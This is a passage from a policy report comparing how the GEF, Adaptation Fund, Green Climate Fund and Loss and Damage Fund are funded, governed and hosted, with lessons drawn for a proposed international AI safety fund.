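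When a treaty's goals conflict with the donors' plan, the plan tends to prevail, at least for the four years it covers. Governments have set a goal of tripling annual payouts from the multilateral climate funds by 2030, but the current replenishment reduces the GEF's allocation for climate change. When Council members pointed this out in June 2026, an official from the climate treaty's secretariat replied that the goal would require better coordination among funds and new sources of money. At the same meeting, Rolph Payet, head of the secretariat for the treaty on organic pollutants, complained that chemicals and waste had long come second to other environmental problems. All six treaties draw on the same fund, so a larger share for one leaves less for the rest.

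Recipients also sometimes ignore the guidance. In one decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) asked the GEF to encourage countries to propose biosafety projects, but the countries write the proposals. The parties have also set a global target for cutting subsidies that harm nature, and GEF staff told the Council that only a few countries had spent their national allocations on it. The parties to an AI treaty could have the same problem if they made verification a priority and let each country choose its own projects.

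### Dividing the money by formula

The GEF divides part of its money among countries through a formula called the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources (STAR), which covers biodiversity, climate change and land degradation. A country's share depends on three main factors: how much a project there could benefit the global environment, how well the country has used money before, and its income, measured by GDP. The formula favours poorer countries and those with large forests, many species or high emissions.

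The Council changed the formula in June 2026. It gave income more weight and added a measure of how quickly countries spend their money. It also lowered the cap on each country's share to 5% of the STAR money for each subject. If $500 million of STAR money were available for biodiversity, even a country with a great deal of rainforest could get at most $25 million.

Council members objected to the formula for different reasons. Some argued that GDP does not measure a small island's exposure to storms and economic shocks, and that countries would lose money as their incomes rose even though they remained vulnerable. Others thought the formula already favoured small islands and the least developed countries too much. The donors aimed to give these two groups 35% of GEF resources, but the new formula would give them about 43% of the STAR money. A few members said that grants elsewhere might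 do more for the global environment, and one wanted large economies excluded. Members also asked the secretariat to analyse why the share of the GEF's portfolio allocated by the formula had shrunk over recent rounds.

An allocation formula gives each country a predictable sum to plan around and makes it harder for donors to favor their allies. It could suit the part of an AI safety fund that trains and equips national evaluators, since every participating country would need some. It suits research much less well, because the best proposals for a verification method might all come from a few cities, and no index estimates how much a grant in a given country would improve safety.

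### The current replenishment and the cost of running the GEF

Donors replenish the GEF every four years. The ninth round, GEF-9, runs from July 2026 to June 2030 and began with pledges of $3.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion in the eighth. Several Council members said they were disappointed. The total rose to nearly $4.4 billion at the October biodiversity conference, according to the GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. The GEF announced that pledges from Denmark and South Korea at the November climate conference raised it above $4.5 billion, still about 15% below the previous round.

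The administrative budget has not fallen with the pledges. GEF (2024) proposed $43.0 million for the year to June 2025, and the budget for the year to June 2027 is $43.8 million, including $36.5 million for the secretariat, $4.1 million for the trustee and $3.1 million for a scientific advisory panel. The evaluation office costs another $8.2 million (GEF Independent Evaluation Office, *FY27 Work Program and Budget of the Independent Evaluation Office*, 2026), bringing the total to about $52 million a year. The standalone Green Climate Fund spends two and a half times as much, though it has a different portfolio.

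The overhead ratio depends heavily on the year chosen. The Council approved $290.6 million of projects in December 2025, as IISD reported, and $141.4 million in June 2026. Running costs of $52 million are 12% of that $432 million total. But that was the last year of a funding period, when countries had already used most of the money, and the total leaves out smaller projects approved between meetings. If the GEF spreads the $4.5 billion evenly over four years, the same running costs would be about 4.6% of each year's spending.

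The Council approves implementing agencies' fees together with project funding. If agencies charged the 8.7% that the South Centre found at another GEF-run fund in 2013, they would collect roughly $340 million over GEF-9, compared with about $208 million for the GEF's own offices. On those assumptions, an AI safety fund that used a host institution but paid researchers directly could save more than one that built its own secretariat and paid them through agencies.

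### The plastics treaty

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution under UNEP since 2022. Much of the dispute is about whether to limit plastic production, but countries also disagree over who should pay and through which fund. At an online meeting in June 2025, delegates from Djibouti, Bangladesh, Ecuador and Fiji called for a dedicated fund. Environment Africa Magazine's *Global South Unites in Call for Robust Financial Mechanism for Plastics Treaty* reports that speakers there said 151 countries, mostly in the Global South, wanted a standalone multilateral fund. The speakers also said the draft treaty's language on finance was voluntary and fragmented. Two campaign groups hosted the meeting, so the figure comes from supporters of such a fund.

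On the other side, a GEF Council member argued in June 2026 that the GEF was the only viable option, and several members opposed creating more environmental funds when governments could make better use of existing ones. The GEF already has a trustee, agencies and rules, so it could probably start sooner, but it would be taking on another treaty with less money than in the last round. A new fund would not solve the shortage by itself, because it would have to ask many of the same finance ministries for contributions.

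A treaty can use more than one fund. The mercury treaty names the GEF as one entity in its financial mechanism, which allows for others. The plastics negotiators could use the GEF for large projects and create a smaller fund, governed by the treaty's parties, for work that the GEF neglects, although they would have to pay for two sets of staff.

The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without a plastics treaty. Negotiators there were still adding missing ideas to the article on finance and had agreed to discuss the options for the fund informally (UNEP, 2025). Heads of delegation met again in Bangkok in September 2026 to look for common ground (Anews, *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*, 2026). Formal talks resume in March 2027, when the chair thinks a deal is possible (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Preparations include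 plans to make the financial mechanism operational at the first conference of the parties (IISD, *Chair of Plastic Pollution Treaty Talks Updates on Intersessional Progress*). At the end of 2026, governments had agreed on neither the GEF nor a new fund.

### The biodiversity convention

The biodiversity dispute is older. Article 21 of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity provides for a financial mechanism guided by the parties, and Article 39 made the GEF the interim institution to run it. The parties have never chosen a permanent one. Third World Network notes that developing countries have long wanted a dedicated fund under the COP's authority.

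In 2022 the parties adopted a new set of global targets, and in 2023 the GEF launched the Global Biodiversity Framework Fund to help pay for them. It is separate from the GEF's main trust fund, but the GEF administers it, so the new fund did not settle the argument over control. Talks in Cali in late 2024 failed to produce a finance strategy. According to Scoop's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*, some developing countries pressed for a fund that the COP would manage, citing problems with the GEF's governance and with access to its money.

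The Democratic Republic of the Congo has given practical reasons for leaving the GEF. UA.News' *COP17 agrees criteria for biodiversity financing institution* reported that Daniel Mukubi, an official in the country's environment ministry, said the GEF approved one of its projects quickly but the money was still out of reach more than a year later. He considers the procedures too complex for developing countries and Indigenous peoples. The GEF's rules partly support his complaint. When Council members asked in June 2026 whether national organisations could become implementing agencies, the secretariat replied that they lacked the geographical reach and scale needed. A country like his therefore has to work through an international agency or another large intermediary.

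Donors have defended the existing arrangement. Canada told the parties that the GEF and its new biodiversity fund were successful, and cited the fund's first programme of projects as a sign that money was reaching countries. Creating another fund would also take time. The GEF has paid out a much larger share of its approved money than the Green Climate Fund, the main standalone alternative. An independent fund might give developing countries more control without paying them any faster, especially if it relied on the same agencies.

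Both sides can use the biodiversity fund's finances to support their case. By early 2025 it had raised only $383 million, from 12 developed countries, according to changemakr.asia. Six contributors pledged another $60 million in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2026) found that the fund depended on a highly concentrated group of contributors and that its funding had limited predictability. Critics can say that the GEF has failed to attract money. But the GEF already has the voting rules donors prefer, and it is hard to see why they would give more to a fund where they had less control.

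In Rome in February 2025, the parties agreed to have a permanent mechanism but left its form open. They may entrust it to "one or more entities, new, reformed or existing", which Carbon Brief explained could mean a new institution or a reform of the present arrangement. In October 2026, at COP17 in Yerevan, they adopted criteria for choosing. They also agreed to broaden the group of contributors on a voluntary basis, according to The Straits Times' *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reported that developed countries had wanted more states to pay, while developing countries stressed rich countries' existing obligations. Under the compromise, it reported, a state becomes a donor only with its explicit consent.

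The parties postponed the choice between a new fund and existing institutions until COP18, in Quito in 2028. If they choose a new fund, they will discuss at the following conference, in 2030, how to put it into operation. By then, the GEF's interim role will have lasted almost four decades. States that accept a temporary host for an AI safety fund could write an expiry date into the agreement, so that keeping the host past that date would require a new decision.

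## The Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund

While the GEF stayed at the World Bank, developing countries won two more funds under the climate treaties. Donors cannot outvote them on either board. The Adaptation Fund helps countries cope with floods, droughts and rising seas. Developing countries hold most of its board seats, and it started with an income that no donor controlled, but it has always borrowed its staff. The much larger Green Climate Fund (GCF) pays for cutting emissions as well as for adaptation. It employs its own staff in South Korea and depends on whatever governments choose to give.

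### A fund with its own income

In November 2001, governments meeting in Marrakech agreed to create the Adaptation Fund to serve the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. They took another five years to settle even its interim arrangements, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Matters Related to the Adaptation Fund* (2026).

The Protocol let rich countries meet part of their limits by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. The fund received 2% of the credits from most projects and sold them. According to the Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*, this levy was originally meant to finance the entire fund, including its administration.

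The credits came from projects in developing countries, so those countries could argue that the money was not aid and that donors had no special claim to control it. The board's make-up fits that argument. According to UNEG's *Technical Evaluation Reference Group of the Adaptation Fund*, about 69% of the 16 members come from developing countries, which works out at 11 seats. The board decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, with one vote per member. If all 16 vote, two-thirds means 11 votes, so developing countries can approve a project even if every donor objects. Neither the ozone fund nor the GEF allows this.

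### When the levy lost its value

The levy brought in credits, so the fund's income depended on their price. If a wind farm earned 100,000 credits, the fund received 2,000, worth $40,000 at $20 each and $1,000 at 50 cents. Prices fell by roughly that much between 2008 and the end of 2012. Most buyers were European companies, and they needed fewer credits after the recession cut their emissions, while new projects kept adding to the supply. The European Union also restricted which credits its companies could use.

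The fund then had to ask governments for voluntary contributions. Developing countries kept their majority on the board, but donors now decided how much it could spend. Climate Funds Update (2026) puts the fund's approvals at $189 million in 2019 and $209 million in 2025. Over the same period the GCF's annual approvals for adaptation rose from $204 million to $1.3 billion.

The Adaptation Fund specialises in small projects. At the end of 2025 it had $715 million available for new ones, about $100 million more than a year earlier and more than three times what it had approved that year. At least recently, something other than money has limited the fund, so it would be too simple to say that donors underfunded it because they didn't control it.

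The levy may return, because the 2015 Paris Agreement set up a new carbon market that must give the fund 5% of its credits. In 2018 the parties decided that the fund would leave the Kyoto Protocol and serve only the Paris Agreement once that share "becomes available". Eight years later, SLYCAN Trust found that it was still unclear how to tell when that had happened. In March 2023 the board asked its secretariat to keep consulting the trustee and the climate treaty's secretariat about the move, and it was still discussing the move two years later (Adaptation Fund, 2025).

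An AI safety fund could avoid the price problem by collecting its levy in money. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal for a pool worth 0.05% of AI companies' capital spending, income would halve if spending halved, but it would fall by 97% only if the industry collapsed. The political problem would remain, because governments that host AI companies could narrow the definition of the spending that counts, just as governments could shrink the demand for carbon credits by changing the rules that created it.

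### Direct access and a German law

The Adaptation Fund's main innovation was direct access, which lets a national institution, such as an environment ministry or a development bank, receive money without going through a UN agency or an international bank. The institution must first pass accreditation, a review of its finances and management. It then designs the project, handles the money and answers to the fund's board.

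Direct access created a legal problem. A UN agency has standing agreements with donors and trustees, but a national institution needs someone to contract with, and the board was only a committee of a treaty's members, with no legal personality of its own. Two parties to the Protocol offered to give the board legal personality, and Adaptation Fund Board (2009) records the decision to accept Germany's offer. The board's chair signed a memorandum with the German government in December 2010. The Bundestag's *Act to establish the legal capacity of the Adaptation Fund Board* (2011) followed on February 1, about fifteen months after the board's decision.

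The Act allowed the board to sign contracts with recipients, "especially in the case of direct access", as the Adaptation Fund announced at the time. The board had already approved its first projects in September 2010, including one through a Senegalese institution, so it could make decisions without the Act. But operating without it would have been a poor basis for years of payments.

The founders of an AI safety fund could easily copy this arrangement. A country that wanted to host the fund's board could pass a short law allowing the board to contract directly with university laboratories. But that law wouldn't bind courts in other countries, and the parliament that passed it could repeal it.

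### An interim host for nineteen years

The board is legally based in Bonn, but its staff stayed in Washington with the GEF, as IISD reported in 2009. Its money is also in Washington, with the World Bank as trustee. The parties invited the Bank to take this role "on an interim basis" in a December 2007 decision, which Adaptation Fund (2020) quotes. Nineteen years later, the Bank is still the trustee and the GEF still provides the secretariat.

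The World Bank now charges the Adaptation Fund more for hosting. According to the Fund's *Work Plans and Administrative Budgets of the Board and Secretariat* (2026), the Bank began recovering a hosting fee in the year to June 2024. The fee is capped at 11% of direct costs under a deal the GEF negotiated with the Bank, and comes to almost $2 million for the year to June 2027. The Bank's full rate is 18.35%, and the Bank records the difference, about $1.3 million on that year's budget, as a liability of the GEF units concerned. A fund that budgets for the capped rate could face a larger bill if the Bank decides to collect the difference.

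The larger problem has been recruitment. In the year to June 2026, the secretariat expected to spend $6.3 million of the $8.4 million the fund's board had approved for personnel. It attributed the shortfall partly to a hiring slowdown across the World Bank, which was part of the Bank's austerity measures. The secretariat had to go through the extra hiring steps even though the fund's money was separate and its board had approved the posts. The fund's unspent balance was growing at the time, though slow hiring was probably only one reason.

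For an AI safety fund, a hiring freeze at the host could be worse than a high fee. Few people can judge proposals on verifying AI systems, and AI companies can make them job offers within days. Before signing with the host, the founders could ask for a written exemption from hiring freezes for posts the fund pays for itself.

### Starting from nothing in Songdo

In December 2010, at a conference in Cancún, the parties to the climate treaty decided to create the GCF. They wanted it to be a separate institution, so its board had to find a city, a director and a staff. In October 2012 the board chose Songdo, a new business district near Seoul, over bids from Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland and Switzerland. The secretariat opened there at the end of 2013. The board approved the first projects in November 2015, almost five years after Cancún.

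The Adaptation Fund took almost nine years to approve a project, even though it borrowed its staff. Much of the delay came from its treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect only in 2005. The parties didn't set up the fund's board until the end of 2007, and the board approved its first project less than three years later. A host institution can shorten recruitment and rule-writing, but it can't speed up ratification.

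| | Adaptation Fund | Green Climate Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to create the fund | November 2001 | December 2010 |
| First approved projects | September 2010 | November 2015 |
| Yearly running costs | $17.6 million (year to June 2026) | $131.7 million (2025) |
| Approvals in 2025 | $209 million | $3.26 billion |
| Overhead ratio | 8.4% | 4.0% |

The running costs cover the board, secretariat, trustee and evaluators, and the Adaptation Fund's figure includes the hosting fee. Relative to the funding approved, the standalone GCF's overhead is half that of the hosted Adaptation Fund, mostly because the GCF operates on a larger scale. If the GCF had approved only as much as the Adaptation Fund in 2025, with the same running costs, its overhead would have been 63% of approvals.

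The GCF's large loans and investments also lower its ratio of running costs to funding. Grants make up only 44% of the money it has approved, and one desalination project in Jordan received $295 million. The board approved 50 projects in 2025, so running costs came to about $2.6 million per new project, although the same staff also supervise hundreds of older ones. At that rate, a fund making $10 million research grants would have running costs equal to 26% of the money it granted. An AI safety fund would therefore need a far simpler process than the GCF's, whoever employed its staff.

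The GCF employs several hundred people, whereas the Adaptation Fund's staff budget of $7.1 million would pay for perhaps a few dozen at Washington salaries. The GCF has had to work on managing its own staff well beyond its early years. Climate Funds Update reports that in 2025 it reorganised its secretariat under an almost completely new leadership team and adopted new staff regulations, job structures and pay scales. A hosted fund would have used its host's staff rules and pay scales, whether or not they suited it.

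### Immunity, one country at a time

International organisations usually have privileges and immunities, which protect them from lawsuits, taxes and searches in the countries where they work. These protections are meant to stop one member state from interfering with an organisation that belongs to many. Most international organisations get them from their founding treaty, and every state that joins the treaty accepts them.

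The GCF has no founding treaty of its own. Its governing instrument, which the parties to the climate treaty approved in 2011, declares that the fund has legal personality and will have the immunities it needs. UNFCCC (2011), a paper for the fund's designers, had noted that governments and courts may not recognise an institution's legal status unless their own national laws grant it. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund don't have this problem, because their founding agreements settle their legal status.

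The GCF therefore has to negotiate with each country separately. In 2014 the parties urged developing countries to sign bilateral agreements with it. The GCF reports that by July 2026 it had 33 of these, besides its headquarters agreement with South Korea. Many are with small island states, and none is with India, Brazil or Indonesia. The fund has approved projects in 135 countries, so the agreements cover at most a quarter of them. At the same pace, it would need more than three decades to cover the rest.

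The fund's report to the climate conference describes the risks of operating without legal immunity. If villagers sued over damage from a dam that a UN agency was building with the fund's money, the court would dismiss the agency from the case because it has immunity. The fund may not have immunity, and would then have to pay any damages alone, with no way to recover them from the agency. A country could also tax the fund's money or refuse visas to its staff, and local authorities could search and seize the evidence its investigators collect. The fund says it has already had to move some meetings to other countries.

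These are mostly warnings about the future, and the fund has an interest in making them sound serious. It has still approved $20.4 billion of projects. But the problem is growing. In March 2026 the board chose Panama City, Amman, Nairobi, Abidjan and Suva for new regional offices, and none of the five host countries had signed one of the 33 agreements, though Panama's president had recognised the fund's immunities by executive resolution.

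Protection from searches and lawsuits would matter more to an AI safety fund than to the climate funds. It might hold confidential test results from several companies, and a company that disliked an evaluation could sue the people who paid for it. An AI treaty could give the fund legal personality and immunities, which each state would accept on joining. If a summit declaration created the fund instead, its staff would have to get countries to sign separate agreements, as the GCF does. About a dozen agreements might be enough, since few countries have leading AI developers, but those countries would have the most to protect and would probably be the slowest to sign.

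### Who receives the money

The GCF copied direct access from the Adaptation Fund. By July 2026 it had accredited 177 organisations, of which 119 were national or regional bodies with direct access and 58 were international. Although developing countries' own institutions made up two-thirds of these partners, they received only 18% of the funding approved in the first half of 2026. At its two meetings in that period, the board approved 28 projects worth $1.327 billion, of which nine, worth $237 million, went through direct-access bodies. One World Bank energy programme in Africa received $250 million, more than all nine together.

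The 18% figure is generous because the fund counts the Korean aid agency's $25 million project in Ethiopia as direct access. National bodies often propose smaller projects, and many are new to the fund, so their share may rise. The fund describes its progress with them as modest. Letting them apply has not been enough to give them a large share. An AI safety fund that opened its calls to every country might still send most of its grants to the same few laboratories unless it also paid newcomers to prepare proposals.

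Accreditation has been a bottleneck at the Green Climate Fund. Devex's *GCF board approves record $1.2B in funding and accreditation overhaul* called the old system "often-criticized". The board replaced it in 2025, and the secretariat now aims to prepare each new application for the board within nine months. The fund also has a pilot in which an organisation qualifies for a single project rather than the whole programme. After three years, the pilot had drawn 144 submissions and produced 12 projects worth $625 million. Single-project accreditation would suit research better, because a university laboratory with one good idea has little reason to become a permanent partner.

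The GCF has become faster in other ways. Organisations that submit a short project outline now wait less than two months on average for a response, down from more than two years. Of 39 full proposals that arrived between January 2025 and July 2026, the secretariat had prepared 16 for the board within nine months, and only one had fallen behind schedule. Payments still lag behind approvals. The fund had paid out $6.9 billion, or 34% of the funding it had approved, slightly more than the 31% in the review for the G20.

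The secretariat made these changes about ten years after the first projects, and did not need a host's permission. The GEF Council, by comparison, could not change the World Bank's travel rules. Independence let the GCF fix its own procedures, but it worked with seriously flawed ones for most of a decade.

### From consensus to a vote

The GCF's board has 24 members, split evenly between developed and developing countries. In its first years it could decide only by consensus, so any one member could block a project. The founding document required the board to write a voting procedure for cases where consensus failed, but the board could adopt one only by consensus.

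The problem with requiring consensus became obvious in July 2018, when a Green Climate Fund board meeting in Songdo broke down in arguments over the agenda and the fund's next round of contributions. The board approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. A year later the board agreed that when consensus fails, a proposal passes if at least 80% of those voting support it, unless four or more members from either the developed or the developing countries vote against it.

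If all 24 members vote, 80% means 20 votes. A proposal with 20 votes passes if two of its four opponents come from each group, but fails if all four come from the same group. As on the ozone fund's committee, any five members together can block a proposal, but no single government can. Projects pass much more easily under the Adaptation Fund's rule, since it takes six opponents out of 16 to stop one.

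Founders of an AI safety fund would benefit from agreeing on a voting rule before the board first meets, when nobody knows which projects the rule will block. After that, members who have learned to use a veto have a reason to keep it.

### The United States stops paying, then leaves

The United States promised $3 billion to the GCF's first round and eventually paid $2 billion. It is not listed as a contributor to either later round. Devex reported that in 2025 President Trump reneged on a $4 billion commitment, which combined the unpaid part of the first promise with a later one. On January 8, 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) announced the end of U.S. participation in the fund.

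Until then the United States had kept its seat. Votes at the GCF don't depend on contributions, so a government could pay nothing into a four-year round and still help decide how to spend other countries' money. The United States lost its seat only by leaving the fund. Board members must come from parties to the climate treaty (Green Climate Fund, 2026), and the administration had also ordered withdrawal from the treaty. By the end of July, other developed countries filled all 12 of the group's seats.

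Other donors more than covered the first gap. Excluding the US contribution, the first round came to $7.3 billion. The second, for 2020 to 2023, raised $9.9 billion, 35% more, with Germany doubling its contribution in euros. Donors look less likely to cover a gap again. In May 2026 the United Kingdom told the fund that it would cut its pledge to the current round from £1.62 billion to £815 million, a cut of about $1 billion at the fund's reference exchange rate. The United Kingdom also keeps its seat.

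None of this has yet reduced what the board approves. The Green Climate Fund's *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026) reported in October that approvals had passed $3 billion again. They stood at $1.327 billion in July, so the October meeting must have added at least about $1.7 billion, which would be the most the board has ever approved at one meeting.

Part of the explanation is a change in accounting. In July the board adopted a new risk-based method for calculating how much it can safely promise. The fund estimates that this added more than $4 billion to what it could commit in the current round, roughly the amount the United States had withheld. The method may well be sound, since the old one could have left money idle. But it brings in no new contributions, and by the end of July donors had paid only $5.5 billion of the $10 billion they had formally confirmed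 for the round. The next round will be a better test of whether donors still support the fund. The first pledge for that round, which Green Climate Fund (2026) called historic, came in November 2026 from Solomon Islands, a country that would normally receive the fund's money.

An American exit could hurt an AI safety fund more than it hurt the GCF. The GCF lost money, which other donors could replace for a time. An AI fund might also lose access to the companies whose systems it was supposed to help check.

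### Control without votes

Browne, in *Rethinking governance in international climate finance*, describes how successive principles of climate finance shifted decisions from contributors towards recipient countries. Graham and Serdaru, in *International Organization*, give a reason to doubt that power on these boards has shifted as much as it appears to have. They argue that powerful states can control an international organisation through its funding rules instead of through weighted votes, the means most scholars assume they use. A donor that can't get more votes than other members may accept equal voting if it can earmark its contribution, which leaves the board to vote only on the money that donors haven't earmarked.

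The evidence comes from the design of climate finance institutions, which are useful to compare because the same governments have agreed to very different voting rules in different funds. Comparing written rules can show which ones occur together, but it is weaker evidence of why governments chose them. For example, donors might allow earmarks simply to win support from parliaments that like to see their country credited for a project.

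The Adaptation Fund's early years fit the argument badly. Donors gave up both kinds of control at once by accepting a minority of the votes and an automatic income that they couldn't earmark. They may have minded less because the levy took credits from projects abroad and cost their treasuries nothing directly. After the price of those credits collapsed, donors regained influence over the fund's size without any change to its rules.

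The GCF fits better, though its donors exert influence through the form of their money, which is subtler than earmarking. Its published pledges separate grants from loans and capital, but don't reserve money for particular countries or themes. In the first round, France offered €285 million of its €774 million as loans, plus €57 million as a cushion against losses. Britain gave £576 million of its £720 million as capital. Because the fund has to repay loans, in practice it must lend that money to projects that can pay it back, such as solar farms, and can't give it to a village that needs a sea wall. France can therefore influence the mix of projects without casting a vote.

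Withholding money is a less precise way to steer a fund than earmarking it. US withholding left the GCF with less money, but there is little sign that it changed what the fund paid for. Adaptation, which rarely earns a return, has reached half of the portfolio. A government that wants to steer a fund therefore has good reason to earmark money rather than withhold it, as one would expect from Graham and Serdaru's argument.

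Large donors to an AI safety fund with equal votes would probably ask to earmark their contributions, and they would have respectable reasons, such as keeping sensitive verification work among allies. The founders could refuse and accept a smaller fund, or they could allow earmarks up to a limit, as the ozone fund does by letting donors count their own projects towards 20% of what they owe. Loans would be less of a worry than in climate finance, because safety research seldom produces income to repay them. Donors could instead contribute computing power or access to models, which would give them just as much influence over the research, so a limit on earmarks would need to count these contributions too.

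## The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage exists to help developing countries recover from climate harm they could not prevent, such as a town wrecked by a cyclone or farmland lost to the sea. Governments agreed to create it in Egypt in November 2022. The Green Climate Fund had taken almost five years to approve its first project, and the Adaptation Fund's interim host had stayed for well over a decade. Governments argued for a year about whether to risk a slow start or an interim host that stayed too long. They then made the World Bank the host for four years, with eleven conditions and a way to end the arrangement. The contracts are public and detailed, so the founders of an AI safety fund could use them as a first draft.

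### The argument over the host

A committee of governments designed the fund during 2023. By August its members largely agreed that the World Bank should hold the money as interim trustee, according to the UNFCCC's *Co-Chairs Summary Note on the Fund* (2023). They disagreed about who should employ the staff. Developed countries, especially the United States, wanted the Bank to employ them, because it already had lawyers, accountants and payment systems and so was expected to start sooner than a new institution.

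Eco-Business' *Jubilation for COP28 loss and damage deal* reported that developing countries worried that hosting the fund at the World Bank would bring high costs, slow procedures and US influence. The United States is the Bank's largest shareholder and has in practice always picked its president. Developing countries also wanted their governments and local organisations to have direct access to the money, whereas funds at the Bank usually channel money through development banks and UN agencies. Devex's *Loss and damage talks break down* reported that the talks collapsed in autumn 2023 because of the push to make the Bank the host.

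In November developing countries agreed to let the World Bank host the fund, but set two conditions. The board had to be free to choose its own director and to write its own eligibility criteria, even where these differed from the Bank's, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Selection of World Bank to host new Loss and Damage Fund* (2023). The final deal included both conditions.

### The compromise in Dubai

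The climate conference in Dubai adopted the deal on its opening day, November 30, 2023, through matching decisions under the climate treaty (1/CP.28) and the Paris Agreement (5/CMA.5). Paragraph 20 lists the eleven conditions. The decisions also gave the board the legal capacity to sign contracts, so it could negotiate with the Bank as a separate party.

The fund's board has 26 members, 14 from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a four-fifths majority of those voting. If everyone votes, a proposal needs 21 votes, so the developing-country members need at least seven votes from developed-country members, and any six members can block a proposal. The developing countries' majority therefore gives them much less power than it does on the Adaptation Fund's board.

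*Matters relating to the operationalization of the Fund* (2024), from the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, describes three checkpoints that the decisions set. The Bank had six months to accept the conditions, or the board would start looking for a host country. The Bank had eight months to submit contracts, and the board would recommend a standalone institution if it found that the contracts did not secure the conditions. After four years, an independent assessor reviews the Bank's performance as host. If the board then finds the conditions unmet, the treaty's parties are to make the fund independent or take "any other course of action deemed appropriate". That last phrase considerably weakens the exit clause, because it lets the parties keep the Bank as host even if the conditions are unmet.

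The early deadlines seem to have worked. The Bank accepted the conditions on June 10, 2024, days before its deadline, and submitted the contracts on August 12, the last day allowed. The Philippines, which the board had chosen as its legal home, passed a law giving the board legal personality on August 28, according to *Board of Loss and Damage Fund endorses agreements with World Bank* (Palmuu, 2024). That was four months after the board first met, whereas Germany took about fifteen months to give the Adaptation Fund's board the same status. The board's co-chairs and the Bank signed the contracts on October 25.

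### What the contracts give each side

Two World Bank contracts put the conditions into practice. The *Agreement on the Hosting Arrangements for the Secretariat of the Fund* covers the staff, and the *Trustee Agreement* covers the money.

| Condition in paragraph 20 | How it works in practice | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Hosting fits the fund's governing instrument | The instrument forms part of the hosting agreement | Disputed |
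| (b) The board chooses the director | The Bank advises without a vote, then employs the person chosen | Board |
| (c) The fund sets its own eligibility criteria | The board writes them | Board |
| (d) The governing instrument overrides Bank policies "where appropriate" | Bank policies still bind the staff and the trustee | Mostly the Bank |
| (e) All developing countries have direct access | The board designs the process, but it must satisfy the trustee | Both |
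| (f) Organisations other than development banks, the IMF and UN agencies can run projects | They go through the same process | Both |
| (g) Countries outside the Bank, such as Cuba, need no case-by-case waiver | The Bank's directors approved aid to non-members in 2024 | Board |
| (h) The trustee can invest idle money | It follows the Bank's investment policies | Bank |
| (i) The fund can accept money from many kinds of source | The trustee vets contributors, and loans need a further agreement | Both |
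| (j) Assets and staff have legal immunity | The Bank's own immunities cover them | Bank |
| (k) Charges are reasonable | The Bank recovers its full costs, and the board approves the budgets | Both |

Condition (j) is the clearest benefit of hosting because it gave the fund, through one contract, what the Green Climate Fund has been negotiating country by country.

The executive director recruits and promotes the staff under the Bank's rules. The staff are Bank employees and, under the Bank's founding articles, owe their duty entirely to the Bank, so the hosting agreement treats their work for the fund as a way of fulfilling that duty. The director answers to the fund's board on the fund's work and to a Bank vice president on administration. The board can have the director dismissed for poor performance, and the Bank can dismiss the director for breaking staff rules or if the hosting arrangement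 ends.

The hosting agreement also requires the director and the Bank to agree on whether a new Bank measure applies to the staff if it would worsen their conditions of employment. Such a clause might have helped the Adaptation Fund during the Bank's hiring slowdown, but it might not cover a freeze on new posts, which does not clearly worsen conditions for people already employed.

The board sets the fiduciary standards, which govern how recipients handle money and prevent fraud, and judges whether recipients meet them. However, recipients' standards must be "functionally equivalent" to those of development banks, meaning that they give the same protection even if the rules differ. The trustee agreement requires the process for judging this to be "satisfactory to the Trustee". As trustee, the Bank can therefore reject the process, though it doesn't assess each applicant itself. Both contracts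 also let the Bank decline to carry out a board decision that changes its services without its consent.

The World Bank (2024) describes itself as a service provider with no decision-making authority over funds of this kind. It does not choose projects, but because it can refuse instructions, it has considerable influence over which kinds of project are possible.

The Bank had reasons to want these protections. In May 2024 it told the co-chairs that it could face lawsuits over harmful projects, damage to its reputation, and a heavy administrative burden from contracts with many organisations. Outside the Adaptation Fund, it also had little experience of paying small or local bodies.

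### How the money moves

A government's pledge to the fund becomes binding only when the government and the trustee sign a contribution agreement, which sets the payment dates. The trustee converts the money into dollars and accounts for it separately from the World Bank's own funds, though it may invest the money together with other trust funds.

After the board approves a grant, it sends the trustee a written instruction through the secretariat. The trustee screens the recipient for links to money laundering and terrorism, signs a financial agreement on the board's behalf and transfers the money. It may refuse an instruction that violates the contracts or the Bank's policies, and it cannot make a payment that the UN Security Council prohibits. After the transfer, the recipient is responsible for how the money is used, as at the Pandemic Fund, and the trustee doesn't have to recover misused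 funds.

This fund's trustee can sign agreements directly with a ministry or a local organisation, while the Pandemic Fund works only through approved agencies. The Bank's directors approved this as a "novel structure" and asked that any later fund with the same arrangement also come to them for approval. An AI safety fund would presumably need their approval too if the Bank were to sign agreements directly with university laboratories.

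The fund also carries most of the legal risk. It must cover the Bank's losses from hosting and from acting as trustee, unless they result directly from the Bank's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. As at the GEF, the Bank may also apply to run projects. In the trustee agreement, the board waived any claim that the Bank's multiple roles create a conflict of interest.

### What hosting costs

The contracts require the fund to cover all of the Bank's costs but set no percentage. Each year the director drafts an administrative budget for the secretariat, the Bank's vice president comments on it and the board approves it. The trustee then transfers the money and adjusts the amount at the end of the year to match the actual cost of the services. The trustee submits its own budget separately. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage's *Retroactive approval of the WB and Trustee Expenses* shows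 that in the first months, from July to December 2024, the Bank's expenses went to the board after the Bank had incurred them.

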